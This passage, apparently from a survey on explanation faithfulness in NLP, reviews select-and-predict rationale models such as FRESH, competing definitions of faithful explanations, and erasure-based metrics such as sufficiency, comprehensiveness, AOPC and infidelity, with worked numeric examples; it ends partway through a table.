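Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided joint training. Their recipe, FRESH, has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on whole texts. This full-text model is called the support model.
2. Apply an attribution method to the support model to score every token. Jain and colleagues tried gradients and attention weights. For the latter, they took the weights that connect each token to a special marker at the start of the text, in the next-to-last layer.
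3. Cut the text. Keep either the k highest-scoring tokens or the span of k neighbouring tokens with the highest total score.
4. Train a new classifier on the extracts, paired with the original labels.

At test time, the support model scores each new text, and the new classifier receives only the extract. With SHAP scores and k = 2, the top-k rule extracts "Great, great" from the film review "Great movie for a great nap!". The contiguous rule extracts "Great movie", whose total score of 0.47 is higher than the 0.41 for "a great".

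Jain and colleagues also tried training a separate network to imitate the selection step. This did not improve results by itself, but it let them add rationales marked by people, which helped slightly on one of two datasets.

"Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction" tested FRESH on five English datasets. It set the rationale length k to the average length of the human rationales, rounded to the nearest 10% of the text, or to 20% for datasets without human rationales. The table gives macro F1 for the best variant of each design.

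| Dataset | Share kept, average text length | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of film-review sentences) | 20% of 17 tokens | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| AGNews (topics of news items) | 20% of 30 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Evidence Inference (results of medical trials) | 10% of 349 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Movies (sentiment of long film reviews) | 30% of 728 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | – |
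| MultiRC (whether an answer fits a passage) | 20% of 297 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

FRESH scored close to the full-text model on the long texts, and its scores varied far less across random seeds than the joint design's. On SST, its attention variants scored between 0.80 and 0.82, while the top-k version of the joint design ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. But SST extracts average only three or four tokens, and FRESH scored much lower there than the full-text model (0.81 versus 0.90).

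The comparison is probably biased in favor of FRESH. FRESH's column shows the best of four variants, while the joint designs' columns show the best of two. Jain and colleagues also ran HardKuma without a hyperparameter search and forced its rationales to a fixed length. Guerreiro and Martins tuned HardKuma carefully, kept its own selection rule and got 0.80 on SST with about 15% of the words.

The result on Movies is also less impressive than it looks. Jain and colleagues asked people to classify 100 film reviews from extracts. Participants were right 92% of the time with the best contiguous FRESH extracts and 84% of the time with random contiguous extracts of the same length. In long reviews, reviewers evidently state their verdict so often that almost any third of the text is enough to identify it.

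### Where these models stand in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still develop select-and-predict models, often with small networks and the same beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used. Stronger language models have not automatically improved them. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap between selected words and human rationales for beer aroma. The original joint design scored 41.8 out of 100 with a small recurrent network and 32.0 with BERT. Yuan, Hu and colleagues suggest that BERT's final layers make the tokens' representations too similar for the selector to distinguish them easily. Their own design uses the lower layers to select and the upper layers to predict, and they report overlap up to 17% higher than earlier methods built on pretrained models.

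The loss of accuracy also persists. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, compared a standard classifier with four jointly trained designs. On film reviews, the standard classifier had an F1 of 0.965 and the others had between 0.930 and 0.955. The gap was wider on abstracts about invasive species, a harder task, where the standard classifier had 0.776 and the others had between 0.618 and 0.753. The comparison did not include FRESH.

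Some methods from 2026 use a second model to help train the selector. *Learn from A Rationalist* trains a small BERT model to make selections partly by learning from a larger one. *TEFM* (2026) selects features of structured data for a fine-tuned large language model. Since derivatives cannot pass through that model during selection, the method trains a small classifier to imitate its predictions and uses the classifier to guide the selector. The selector therefore learns from a different model than the one whose predictions matter, as it also does in FRESH.

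### What "faithful by construction" covers

If $s(x)$ is the mask that the selector produces for a text and $p$ is the predictor, the whole system computes

$$f(x) = p\big(s(x) \odot x\big)$$

where $\odot$ keeps the selected tokens and removes the rest. Two texts that yield the same extract therefore get the same prediction, however much they differ elsewhere. The guarantee is that unselected tokens cannot reach the final classifier. It holds however complicated that classifier is, and nobody has to run a test to establish it.

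Liu and colleagues call this "certification of exclusion" and describe it as a guarantee that unselected input makes no contribution to the prediction. That is slightly too strong, because the selector processes the whole text, so an unselected word can affect the prediction by affecting which words are selected. For example, replacing "nap" with "evening" in the film review may change the support model's scores for all the other tokens. The cut may then keep different words, and the final classifier may output a different class.

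The guarantee also does not depend on the quality of the scores. Jain and colleagues say that the scores need not identify the features that informed the support model's predictions, and that the rationale is faithful to the final classifier. They used attention as a source of scores even though two of them, Jain and Wallace, had argued a year earlier that attention is not explanation. If a random number generator replaced the attribution method, the final classifier would be less accurate, but its rationales would still be faithful by construction.

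FRESH's guarantee cannot be used to rank attribution methods, because all of them get it, including the random one. The accuracy of the final classifier can differ between methods, and it measures how useful the selected tokens are for learning the label. Zhao and colleagues found that DeepLift did badly on a full-text model and well inside FRESH, but the FRESH rationales were faithful to a classifier that DeepLift had never been applied to.

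A bank that already uses a full-text classifier would face the same problem. FRESH would give it a new classifier and a record of the extract that classifier received for each applicant. The new classifier might decide differently about the same applicant, and even if the two agreed, the extract would not show what the old one had relied on.

Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that FRESH cannot readily show why it selected a particular rationale, or how the final classifier uses it. All selected tokens have the same status. A rationale containing 30% of an average film review has about 218 tokens, and the classifier may depend on only three of them. Applying an attribution method to the classifier could help identify those three, but the result would again be a post-hoc explanation, and the user would still have to choose between gradients, baselines and deletions. Even a rationale that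 contains the entire text satisfies the guarantee, although it does not show which tokens the classifier used.

The excluded text may also contain much evidence for the same prediction. Brinner and Zarrieß measured comprehensiveness for the correct class, averaged over rationales of different lengths. On film reviews, it was 0.21 for the joint design of Lei and colleagues, compared with 0.83 for Shapley values on a standard classifier. The low score is compatible with the guarantee. If a review praises a film in ten places and the selector picks two, the other eight can still support the same prediction when the predictor is later given the remaining text.

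### A selector that decides first

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that nothing in the design of a select-and-predict model ensures that it selects the important words before making a prediction. The selector may first make an implicit prediction from the whole text and then choose words that will lead the predictor to the same one, a process they call "predict-select-predict". People who see the extract and the prediction are likely to assume that the selection came first.

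Their example is an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but its training also favours words that people would choose as rationales. It decides on "negative" because of "Iran", but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor outputs "negative", and the user thinks the model made an understandable mistake about the viewer's disappointment. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, although neither word would appear in the rationale.

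Nothing in training discourages the predictor from using the selector's choice of tokens as a signal. In ordinary reviews "disappointed" may be a weak clue, since people also write "not disappointed". But if the selector passes the word on only after deciding that a review is negative, the word becomes as reliable as the selector's own decision. High accuracy therefore does not rule this problem out. In the extreme case, known as encoding, the choice of tokens reveals more about the label than their content does. Liu and colleagues show a positive beer review for which a trained model selected only a full stop as the rationale, though they call the example cherry-picked.

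Separate training partly answers this objection. In the joint designs, the selector is trained to make the predictor succeed, so the two can settle on any signal that works. FRESH removes that incentive because it finishes training the support model before it starts training the final classifier, whose errors therefore never change the selection. An experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg gives this answer some support, though they designed it for another purpose. They trained a network to guess each model's decisions from the mask alone, without any words. On IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, the network was right 69% of the time for the design of Lei and colleagues and 54% for FRESH. FRESH's decisions were harder to guess than those of the jointly trained models on four of six datasets, and easier on the other two.

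Even for FRESH, the guesses beat chance on every dataset, such as 35% on AGNews, where chance is 25%. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that this does not prove that the predictors use the pattern. Text length may also explain part of the result, because a mask is as long as its text and length may be related to the class. In a companion experiment on AGNews, length and counts of punctuation and capital letters in the full texts were enough to guess 41% of decisions.

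FRESH is still a predict-select-predict system, though, even with separate training. The support model learns the task from whole texts, the attribution method scores tokens by their role in that model, and a second classifier predicts from the selected tokens. If the support model relied on "Iran" but the scores favoured "disappointed", the second classifier could learn the same misleading association without joint training. A faithful attribution method would reduce this risk by putting "Iran" in the extract, so the faithfulness of the scores matters even though the guarantee does not require it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a selector could be trusted to summarize only if it had no access to the prediction task, and that no model at the time met this condition.

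They propose accepting that the decision comes first. In their predict-select-verify design, the predictor classifies the full text, the selector then looks for a subset of words, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer for the subset alone. The rationale is evidence for a decision already made and need not include everything that influenced it. Brinner and Zarrieß also classify the full text, using a single model that outputs a mask for each class along with the classification. They train the masks to explain the classification, but do not train the classifier on the masked texts. The classifier's F1 on film reviews was 0.975, slightly higher than the standard classifier's, a difference they attribute to variation between training runs.

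Both designs avoid the loss of accuracy by giving up the guarantee that the classifier did not use the unhighlighted words. The classifier receives every word, so experiments are again needed to determine whether the highlighted ones mattered most.

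## What researchers mean by a faithful explanation

Jain and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it reflects the information a model actually used, and their system, FRESH, meets that standard for its final classifier. A user who wants to know why the system selected certain words could still call the extract unfaithful. Either judgment can be defended under the general definition in Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 paper, which calls an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this definition doesn't specify what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two such processes. They found no standard answer, so they identified three assumptions behind existing tests, without endorsing them.

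A classifier with readable rules makes it easier to see where these assumptions fail. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, describe one that gives a film review a sentiment score:

- 0.9 if the review contains "very good"
- otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice"
- otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good"
- otherwise 0

The review "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7.

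### Three assumptions behind the tests

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions. An explanation that can itself make predictions, such as a small decision tree, is unfaithful if its decisions differ from the model's. Zafar and colleagues relied on this assumption when they compared classifiers with different random starting values.

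Lyu and colleagues reject it because different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list by different steps. Similarly, a second program could classify film reviews by looking up every listed phrase in the review and returning the highest score it finds. It would give the same output as the original rules on every text, because those rules check the phrases in descending order of score. But on the example review, the second program would also find "good" and compare its score of 0.6 with the 0.7 for "nice", while the original rules stop at "nice".

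The prediction assumption holds that a model makes similar decisions on two similar inputs exactly when its reasoning about them is similar. Under this assumption, a method violates faithfulness if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Lyu and colleagues imagine two pictures of a cat that differ only in fur length. A model could recognize the cat by its body shape in one picture and by its ears in the other, in which case the explanations should differ.

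Select-and-predict models provide a counterexample to the prediction assumption. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) replaced single words in film-review sentences with close synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". They tested Lei and colleagues' design and the HardKuma design, and kept only the cases in which the prediction stayed the same. The selected words, or rationale, still changed in 23% of cases for Lei and colleagues' design and 34% for HardKuma. Under the prediction assumption, these changes would count against the rationales, even though each rationale correctly shows what the predictor received.

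Lyu and colleagues advise against using robustness (the stability of explanations under small changes to the input) as a test of faithfulness, though they think stable explanations may be easier to understand. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. But when an explanation is unstable, a robustness test can't show whether the explanation or the model is responsible.

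The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. If it holds, token scores can be faithful. They are unfaithful if deleting the highest-scoring tokens leaves the output unchanged, or if deleting the lowest-scoring ones changes it.

A token's contribution often depends on which other tokens are present. Camburu and colleagues give a second review, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which scores 0.9. Deleting "very" lowers the score by 0.2, because the rule for "nice" then applies. If "nice" is already gone, deleting "very" lowers the score by 0.3, and if "good" is already gone, it changes nothing. The Shapley value of "very" averages over such cases and comes to 0.12, well below the 0.37 for "nice", even though the rules produced the 0.9 without checking for "nice".

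### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail if faithfulness is judged as yes or no. An explanation leaves out information about the model, so researchers who look for an input where it doesn't match what the model did will find one. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". Lyu and colleagues describe the only obvious exception, a complete copy of the model's weights, which would be perfectly faithful but meaningless to the people who need the explanation.

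Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and suggest doing so by task or by input. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful enough for some inputs but not for others. More recent work, including *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), has taken up this view.

The choice of a scale for grading faithfulness was left to other researchers. Grading alone does not settle disagreements between tests, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both matters of degree and can still rank two explanations in opposite orders.

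Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two scales formally. Let $f$ be the classifier, $e(x)$ the explanation for input $x$, and $x'$ another input drawn from those the classifier meets in practice:

$$\text{consistency}(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\big)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ also holds for } x'\big)$$

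In one example, a classifier labels a landscape photograph "savannah" with the explanation "contains a zebra". Another photograph with the same explanation but a different label violates consistency. Another photograph that contains a zebra but gets a different label violates sufficiency, even if its own explanation mentions a baobab tree instead. Averaging over inputs gives a score for the whole system. This sufficiency differs from the erasure test of the same name because it compares whole inputs that share a property, while the erasure test cuts an input down to its rationale.

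Dasgupta and colleagues tested the measures on a linear classifier of film reviews. Highlighting the word with the largest weight scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency, while always highlighting the first word scored 0.37 and 0.48. The measures can therefore distinguish an explainer that uses knowledge of the model from one that does not.

The two measures are less good at detecting empty explanations. Consistency equals the accuracy of a certain procedure for guessing the label from the explanation, so an explanation that just repeated the label would be perfectly consistent. SHAP is also perfectly consistent, because its scores sum to the model's output minus a constant, and two inputs with identical scores must therefore have the same output. Highlighting every word should score 1 on both measures, but it scored 0 in the experiment because the estimate needs repeated explanations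 and none occurred twice. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that two explainers can agree on every finite sample even when one has a true score of 1 and the other 0.5.

Sufficiency also requires a way to tell which other inputs an explanation applies to. A rule or a highlighted word provides one, but a list of attribution scores usually doesn't. *DISCRET* (2024), which adopts both measures, reports sufficiency only for methods that produce rules.

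Both scores depend on the inputs as well as on the model. Dasgupta and colleagues split a census dataset into two populations with different shares of high earners. Of four methods, Anchors, which explains predictions with rules, was the most consistent in one population (0.93), and SHAP was in the other (0.89). The ranking of methods can therefore change even when the definition and the classifier stay the same.

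### What people take an explanation to mean

A year after their first paper, Jacovi and Goldberg called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". One of their examples is the neural module network, a model that assembles named building blocks into a graph and runs it. The graph is an exact record of which block ran when, but other researchers had called such graphs unfaithful when a block's behavior didn't match its name, such as when a block named "count" didn't count.

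Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to people using an explanation both to learn which steps led to which (causal attribution) and to infer a purpose behind the steps (social attribution). In their revised terms, an interpretation is faithful if it accurately describes causal information about the decision. It is also aligned if the model behaves as people infer from it. An accurate causal account violates alignment when it leads people to a false belief about what the model was doing.

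Readers could reasonably interpret highlighted words either as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or as evidence for a decision already made. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with two imaginary select-and-predict models that both output "positive" for a long, mixed review of a book holder. One model highlights enough of the review to serve as a summary. The other highlights only the word "nice", which its selector evidently chose after the decision was made. That word doesn't show whether the product's sturdiness affected the decision.

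Alignment is different from plausibility. If a classifier outputs "positive" because of an exclamation mark, people may find the reason absurd and still understand correctly what happened. Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier paper ruled out using human judgments of an explanation's quality to test faithfulness. Their later paper is compatible with that rule because it uses what people infer from an explanation, not whether they think it is good, to determine what must be true of the model.

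The drawback is that the same highlight can be aligned for one audience and misaligned for another. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and say the right alignment depends on the task and the use. Shanklin and colleagues cite the proposal as a close precedent for their view that the general requirement is incomplete.

### Four readings of the same rationale

Researchers attach at least four meanings to the statement that an explanation is faithful.

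**Prediction.** Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, hold that an observer who has a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's behavior on related inputs. An explanation that leaves the observer's predictions no better, or makes them worse, violates this. They tested it on explanations that 18 language models wrote for their own answers. Other models predicted each model's answer to a slightly different question, with and without the explanation, and the score was

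$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. In one failure, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places. Lyu and colleagues warn that an explanation can score well on such tests by giving away the label. In this test, the observer knows the original answer in both conditions, so an explanation that only repeats it does not raise the score. For attribution scores, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds the condition that the model's training covered the kind of altered input used in the test.

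In the dependence sense, a faithful explanation identifies what the output depends on. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes necessary features as those that change the prediction when altered. A rationale is unfaithful in this sense if removing it leaves the prediction unchanged.

On the **sufficiency** reading, an explanation is faithful if it identifies what is enough to produce the output. A rationale fails this test if the model's output changes when the model is given only the rationale. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures necessity by changing one feature while holding the rest fixed, and sufficiency by holding that feature fixed while varying the rest. A result for one property cannot replace a result for the other. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) notes that in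 logic, if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x, but that this does not hold for causes. For example, oxygen is a necessary cause of fire, but fire is not a sufficient cause of oxygen.

In the mechanistic sense, a faithful explanation describes the model's internal computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's activations at each layer. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) builds on the distinction. An explanation that reaches the right output by the wrong steps is unfaithful in the mechanistic sense. A list of tokens has no intermediate values, so it can at most correctly identify the words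 that the computation used.

The readings give different results for Camburu and colleagues' classifier. Suppose any score above 0.5 counts as "positive", which makes "The movie was good, it was actually nice" positive, and suppose the rationale is the single word "nice".

| Reading | Check | Result for "nice" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Someone who knows only the rationale guesses the effect of deleting "nice" | Fails: the natural guess is that "positive" is lost, but it remains |
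| Dependence | Delete "nice" | Fails: "good" still gives 0.6 |
| Sufficiency | Keep only "nice" | Passes: the score is still 0.7 |
| Mechanism | Follow the rules as they run | Passes in part: the rule for "nice" set the score, after a check for "very good" |

The prediction and dependence criteria agree here, but they give different results if the rationale is "good, nice". Deleting both words lowers the score to 0, so the rationale meets the dependence criterion. It does not help anyone predict the score when only one of the words is deleted. Camburu and colleagues make the same criticism of the Shapley values, 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", which don't show whether the classifier needs both words or whether one is redundant.

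For the program that returns the highest score, the rationale "nice" is still sufficient for "positive", but it doesn't fully describe the mechanism because it omits that the program also read and scored "good". Tests that use only outputs can't detect this omission, because the two programs always produce the same outputs.

Some researchers require an attribution method to give identical explanations for any two models with identical outputs, a principle called implementation invariance. This is reasonable under the prediction, dependence and sufficiency readings of faithfulness, since two such models respond identically to every change in the text. Under the mechanism reading it is a mistake, because a method that follows the principle cannot reflect any difference in how the models produce those outputs. Lyu and colleagues take this latter view when they deny that implementation invariance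 is necessary for faithfulness.

### Why published results are hard to compare

The incompatible findings that Lyu and colleagues describe need not contradict one another. One study might report that a method is faithful because its scores help a second model imitate the original, and another that the same method is unfaithful because deleting its top tokens has little effect. Both could be correct, because the first uses "faithful" to mean that the scores help predict the model's output, and the second uses it to mean that the output depends on the top tokens.

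Many tests check only a necessary condition for faithfulness, so a method that passes one may still fail others. Failing a test is evidence against a method only if the condition really is necessary, and researchers dispute whether robustness and implementation invariance are necessary.

Lyu and colleagues ask researchers to define faithfulness before the evaluation, to state the test's assumptions and where they fail, and preferably to use more than one kind of test. They recommend checks of basic principles, predictions of the model's behavior, and comparisons with models or data whose important features are known. Readers could then tell when two studies had measured different things, though studies using different definitions would still not be comparable.

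### What select-and-predict models satisfy by design

In a select-and-predict model, the rationale satisfies the sufficiency reading for the predictor, because the predictor receives nothing else. It may not satisfy that reading for the whole system. If the system keeps 20% of the tokens and someone enters a 20-word rationale as a new text, the selector will cut it to four words, and the prediction may change.

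The design satisfies only half of the dependence reading, because it prevents the output from depending directly on words outside the rationale but does not ensure that the output depends on the words inside it.

An observer can predict the same output whenever the selected text stays the same, but has to know when an edit will change the selection. Zheng and colleagues tested whether graduate students who knew machine learning could tell. After seeing ten examples of a model's selections, the students had to match two selection patterns to two versions of a sentence that differed by one word. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about as many as by guessing.

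If faithfulness means describing the model's mechanism, the rationale correctly reports one intermediate step, the text that the selector passes to the predictor. Zheng and colleagues compare this text to an image classifier's internal representation just before its final layer. That representation also determines the output, and similar images have similar representations, but researchers rarely accept it as an explanation because they don't understand the network that produced it. In most of these models, the selector is also a neural network that researchers don't understand.

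## Tests that erase tokens from a fixed model

A full-text model reads every word, so its design doesn't show which words it used. Researchers therefore experiment on it, most often by deleting or replacing some of the input tokens and measuring how the output changes. These erasure tests leave the trained model unchanged, and they differ in which tokens they erase and what they measure.

In the formulas below, $s(x)$ is the model's score, usually a probability, for the class it predicts on the full text $x$. When the model runs on an altered text, $s$ is still the score for that original class. $R$ is a rationale, $x^R$ is the text reduced to the rationale, and $x^{\setminus R}$ is the text without it.

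### Keeping the rationale or removing it

The two best-known tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label:

$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x^R)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Sufficiency tests whether the rationale's tokens are enough to produce the prediction, so a smaller drop in the model's confidence is better. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on those tokens, so a larger drop is better, and a negative value means the model became more confident when those tokens were removed. DeYoung and colleagues offered both tests as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

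Comprehensiveness and sufficiency cannot disagree if the model's score is a sum in which each token contributes a fixed amount. Comprehensiveness is then the total contribution of the tokens inside the rationale, and sufficiency is the total contribution of those outside it. The two add up to the same total for every rationale, so a rationale that does better on one test also does better on the other. The tests can conflict only when the effect of one token depends on which others are present.

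The three-token film review, which scores 1.3 in full, has such a dependence, because "superb" and "moving" together add no more than either does alone. With k = 1, the rationale is "superb" under Shapley values, which tie it with "moving", and "!" under leave-one-out. The score is 1.0 when only "superb" is kept and 0.3 when only "!" is kept. Removing "superb" leaves the score at 1.3, while removing "!" lowers it to 1.0.

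| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.3 | 0 |
| ! | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| superb, moving | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| !, superb | 0 | 0.3 |

In the first two rows, "superb" scores better on sufficiency and "!" scores better on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because "superb" is nearly enough for the full score but isn't needed, while the exclamation mark is needed for the full score but is far from enough.

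### Averaging over several lengths

In the last two rows of the table, where each method contributes its two highest-scoring tokens, the rankings reverse on both metrics. The leave-one-out rationale now scores better on sufficiency because it contains everything the model needs, and the two adjectives score better on comprehensiveness because removing both lowers the model's output by 1.0. A result at one value of k may therefore be a poor guide to the result at another.

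DeYoung and colleagues first set k to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. This is convenient, but it lets people's habits determine how many tokens a test removes from a model that may have used more or fewer. They also average over several lengths, adapting a measure for images by Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. That test takes a heatmap, which scores the regions of an image, and destroys the regions one after another, starting with the most relevant. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average drop along the way:

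$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k})\big]$$

Here $S_k$ contains the k highest-ranked regions and $L$ is the number of steps. AOPC tests the order of the regions. A good ranking should make the score fall early, so a larger AOPC is better. For text, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and average the drops. The sufficiency version keeps those tokens instead, and a smaller average is better.

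For the film review, averaging over k = 1 and k = 2 removes the disagreement between the two tests. The Shapley ranking does better on both tests, with 0.3 on sufficiency and 0.5 on comprehensiveness, against 0.5 and 0.3 for leave-one-out. But the tests disagree at each length taken separately, and their agreement on the average comes from weighting the two lengths equally. Someone who needs a one-word explanation has no reason to do that.

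AOPC scores are also hard to compare across models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with toy models that the highest and lowest scores a model allows depend on its inner workings. For example, take the film-review model and the second model that received the same Shapley values, $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.3x_3$. At k = 1, the best possible explanation of the film-review model scores 0.3 on comprehensiveness, because no single deletion lowers the output by more. In the second model, 0.3 is the worst possible score, since deleting either adjective lowers the output by 0.5. The raw scores would therefore make the best explanation of the first model look no better than the worst explanation of the second. *Normalized AOPC* corrects for each model's limits, but this takes considerable computation. The correction matters for claims that one model is easier to explain than another, but it is not needed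 for comparing attribution methods on a single model.

### Deleting tokens until the decision changes

Other tests ignore the probability and look only at the predicted class. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erase items from the top of a ranking downwards until the class changes. If $c(x)$ is the predicted class and $n$ the number of tokens, the result is

$$\text{fraction to flip} = \min\Big\{\frac{k}{n} : c(x^{\setminus S_k}) \neq c(x)\Big\}$$

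and a smaller fraction is better. On this test, the top of the ranking amounts to a claim about the smallest set of items that the decision needs. Checking the claim directly would mean trying every subset, so Serrano and Smith compare rankings with each other. If one ranking changes the decision with fewer erasures, the other did not put the smallest set first.

Their experiments set attention weights to zero inside the network instead of deleting words, then rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1 and reran only the final layers. This tests whether attention correctly ranks the inputs to the attention layer, and it often failed even that limited test. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking the weights by gradient rather than by size found a smaller set whose removal changed the model's decision for more than half of the test texts.

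Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, apply the test to the input words. They also use a shorter version that deletes only the top token and records how often the class changes, where more changes are better. This version treats the explanation as a claim that one token decides the outcome, which is seldom true. Averaged over their datasets and models, deleting the top token changed at most about 14% of predictions for any attention-based ranking, so for most texts this version gives good and bad rankings the same score of zero. Serrano and Smith found something similar and suggest that this happens because a text can contain repeated evidence for its class. For example, a question about sport may signal its topic in several sentences, any of which is enough.

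Suppose the film-review model outputs "positive" whenever its score exceeds 0.5. Deleting the top token does not change the decision under either ranking. Deleting tokens in Shapley order changes it after two of the three deletions, once both adjectives are gone. Leave-one-out order deletes "moving" last, so the decision changes only when the text is empty. The fraction test therefore favours the Shapley ranking, which came second on comprehensiveness at k = 1.

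A decision may also stay the same for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, point out that if the model assigns an empty text to the same class as the original, deleting words is less likely to change the class, even when the explanation ranks the words well. Serrano and Smith leave out texts whose class never changes, while Chan and colleagues keep them and assign the worst score, 1.

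### Predicting how much the output will change

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the set of selected tokens, and the decision-flip tests use only their order. Two further tests also use the sizes of the scores. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as a correlation:

$$\text{faithfulness correlation} = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\ s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S})\Big)$$

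The procedure draws many random feature subsets $S$ of a fixed size and sets the features in each to a baseline value. It then computes the correlation between the resulting drops in output and the sums of the attribution scores over each $S$. The test treats the attribution as a prediction that the drops are proportional to these sums. The correlation ranges from −1 (worst) to 1 (best).

The subset size can decide which method gets the higher correlation. For the film review with subsets of one token, the drops for "superb", "moving" and "!" are 0, 0 and 0.3. These are the leave-one-out scores, so leave-one-out gets a correlation of 1. The Shapley values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 get −1 because they are lowest where the drop is largest. With subsets of two tokens, the drop is 1.0 for deleting both adjectives and 0.3 for deleting either adjective together with "!". The Shapley values sum to 1.0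 for the first pair and 0.8 for each of the others, so their correlation is 1. The leave-one-out scores sum to 0 for the first pair and 0.3 for each of the others, which gives −1. Bhatt and colleagues leave the size as a parameter, and Chan and colleagues include the version that deletes one token at a time among the six tests they compare.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error:

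$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

$I$ is a random change that the test subtracts from the input. If the features are 1 for present and 0 for absent, deleting a set of tokens makes $I$ 1 for those tokens and 0 for the rest, so $\phi^\top I$ is the sum of their scores. The test treats this sum as the predicted fall in the output. Lower infidelity is better, and 0 means every prediction was correct. Multiplying all the scores by ten would leave the correlation unchanged but would usually make infidelity much worse.

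Researchers must also choose the distribution of $I$. Yeh and colleagues prove that if $I$ deletes one token at a time, leave-one-out has the lowest possible infidelity. With a certain weighting of random subsets, the best scores are the Shapley values. As the changes to single features shrink towards zero, the best explanation approaches the gradient. If $I$ always removes the whole text at once, any attribution whose scores sum to the total change is optimal. Yeh and colleagues see it as a strength that one formula covers many methods and can generate new ones. But it also means that the choice of deletions favours particular methods, as Han and colleagues found in their experiments.

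### Four features and three winners

Shanklin and colleagues base their proof about infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness on a single example. A model has four features, all present in the input it is explaining, and a score of 20. Its other relevant scores are as follows:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 (feature 1 removed) | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 (feature 2 removed) | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 (feature 3 removed) | 18 |
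| 1, 2, 3 (feature 4 removed) | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |
| one feature or none | 0 |

Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time therefore lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. There are three candidate attributions for the score of 20, and the rationale for each is its two highest-scoring features.

| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
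|---|---|---|---|---|
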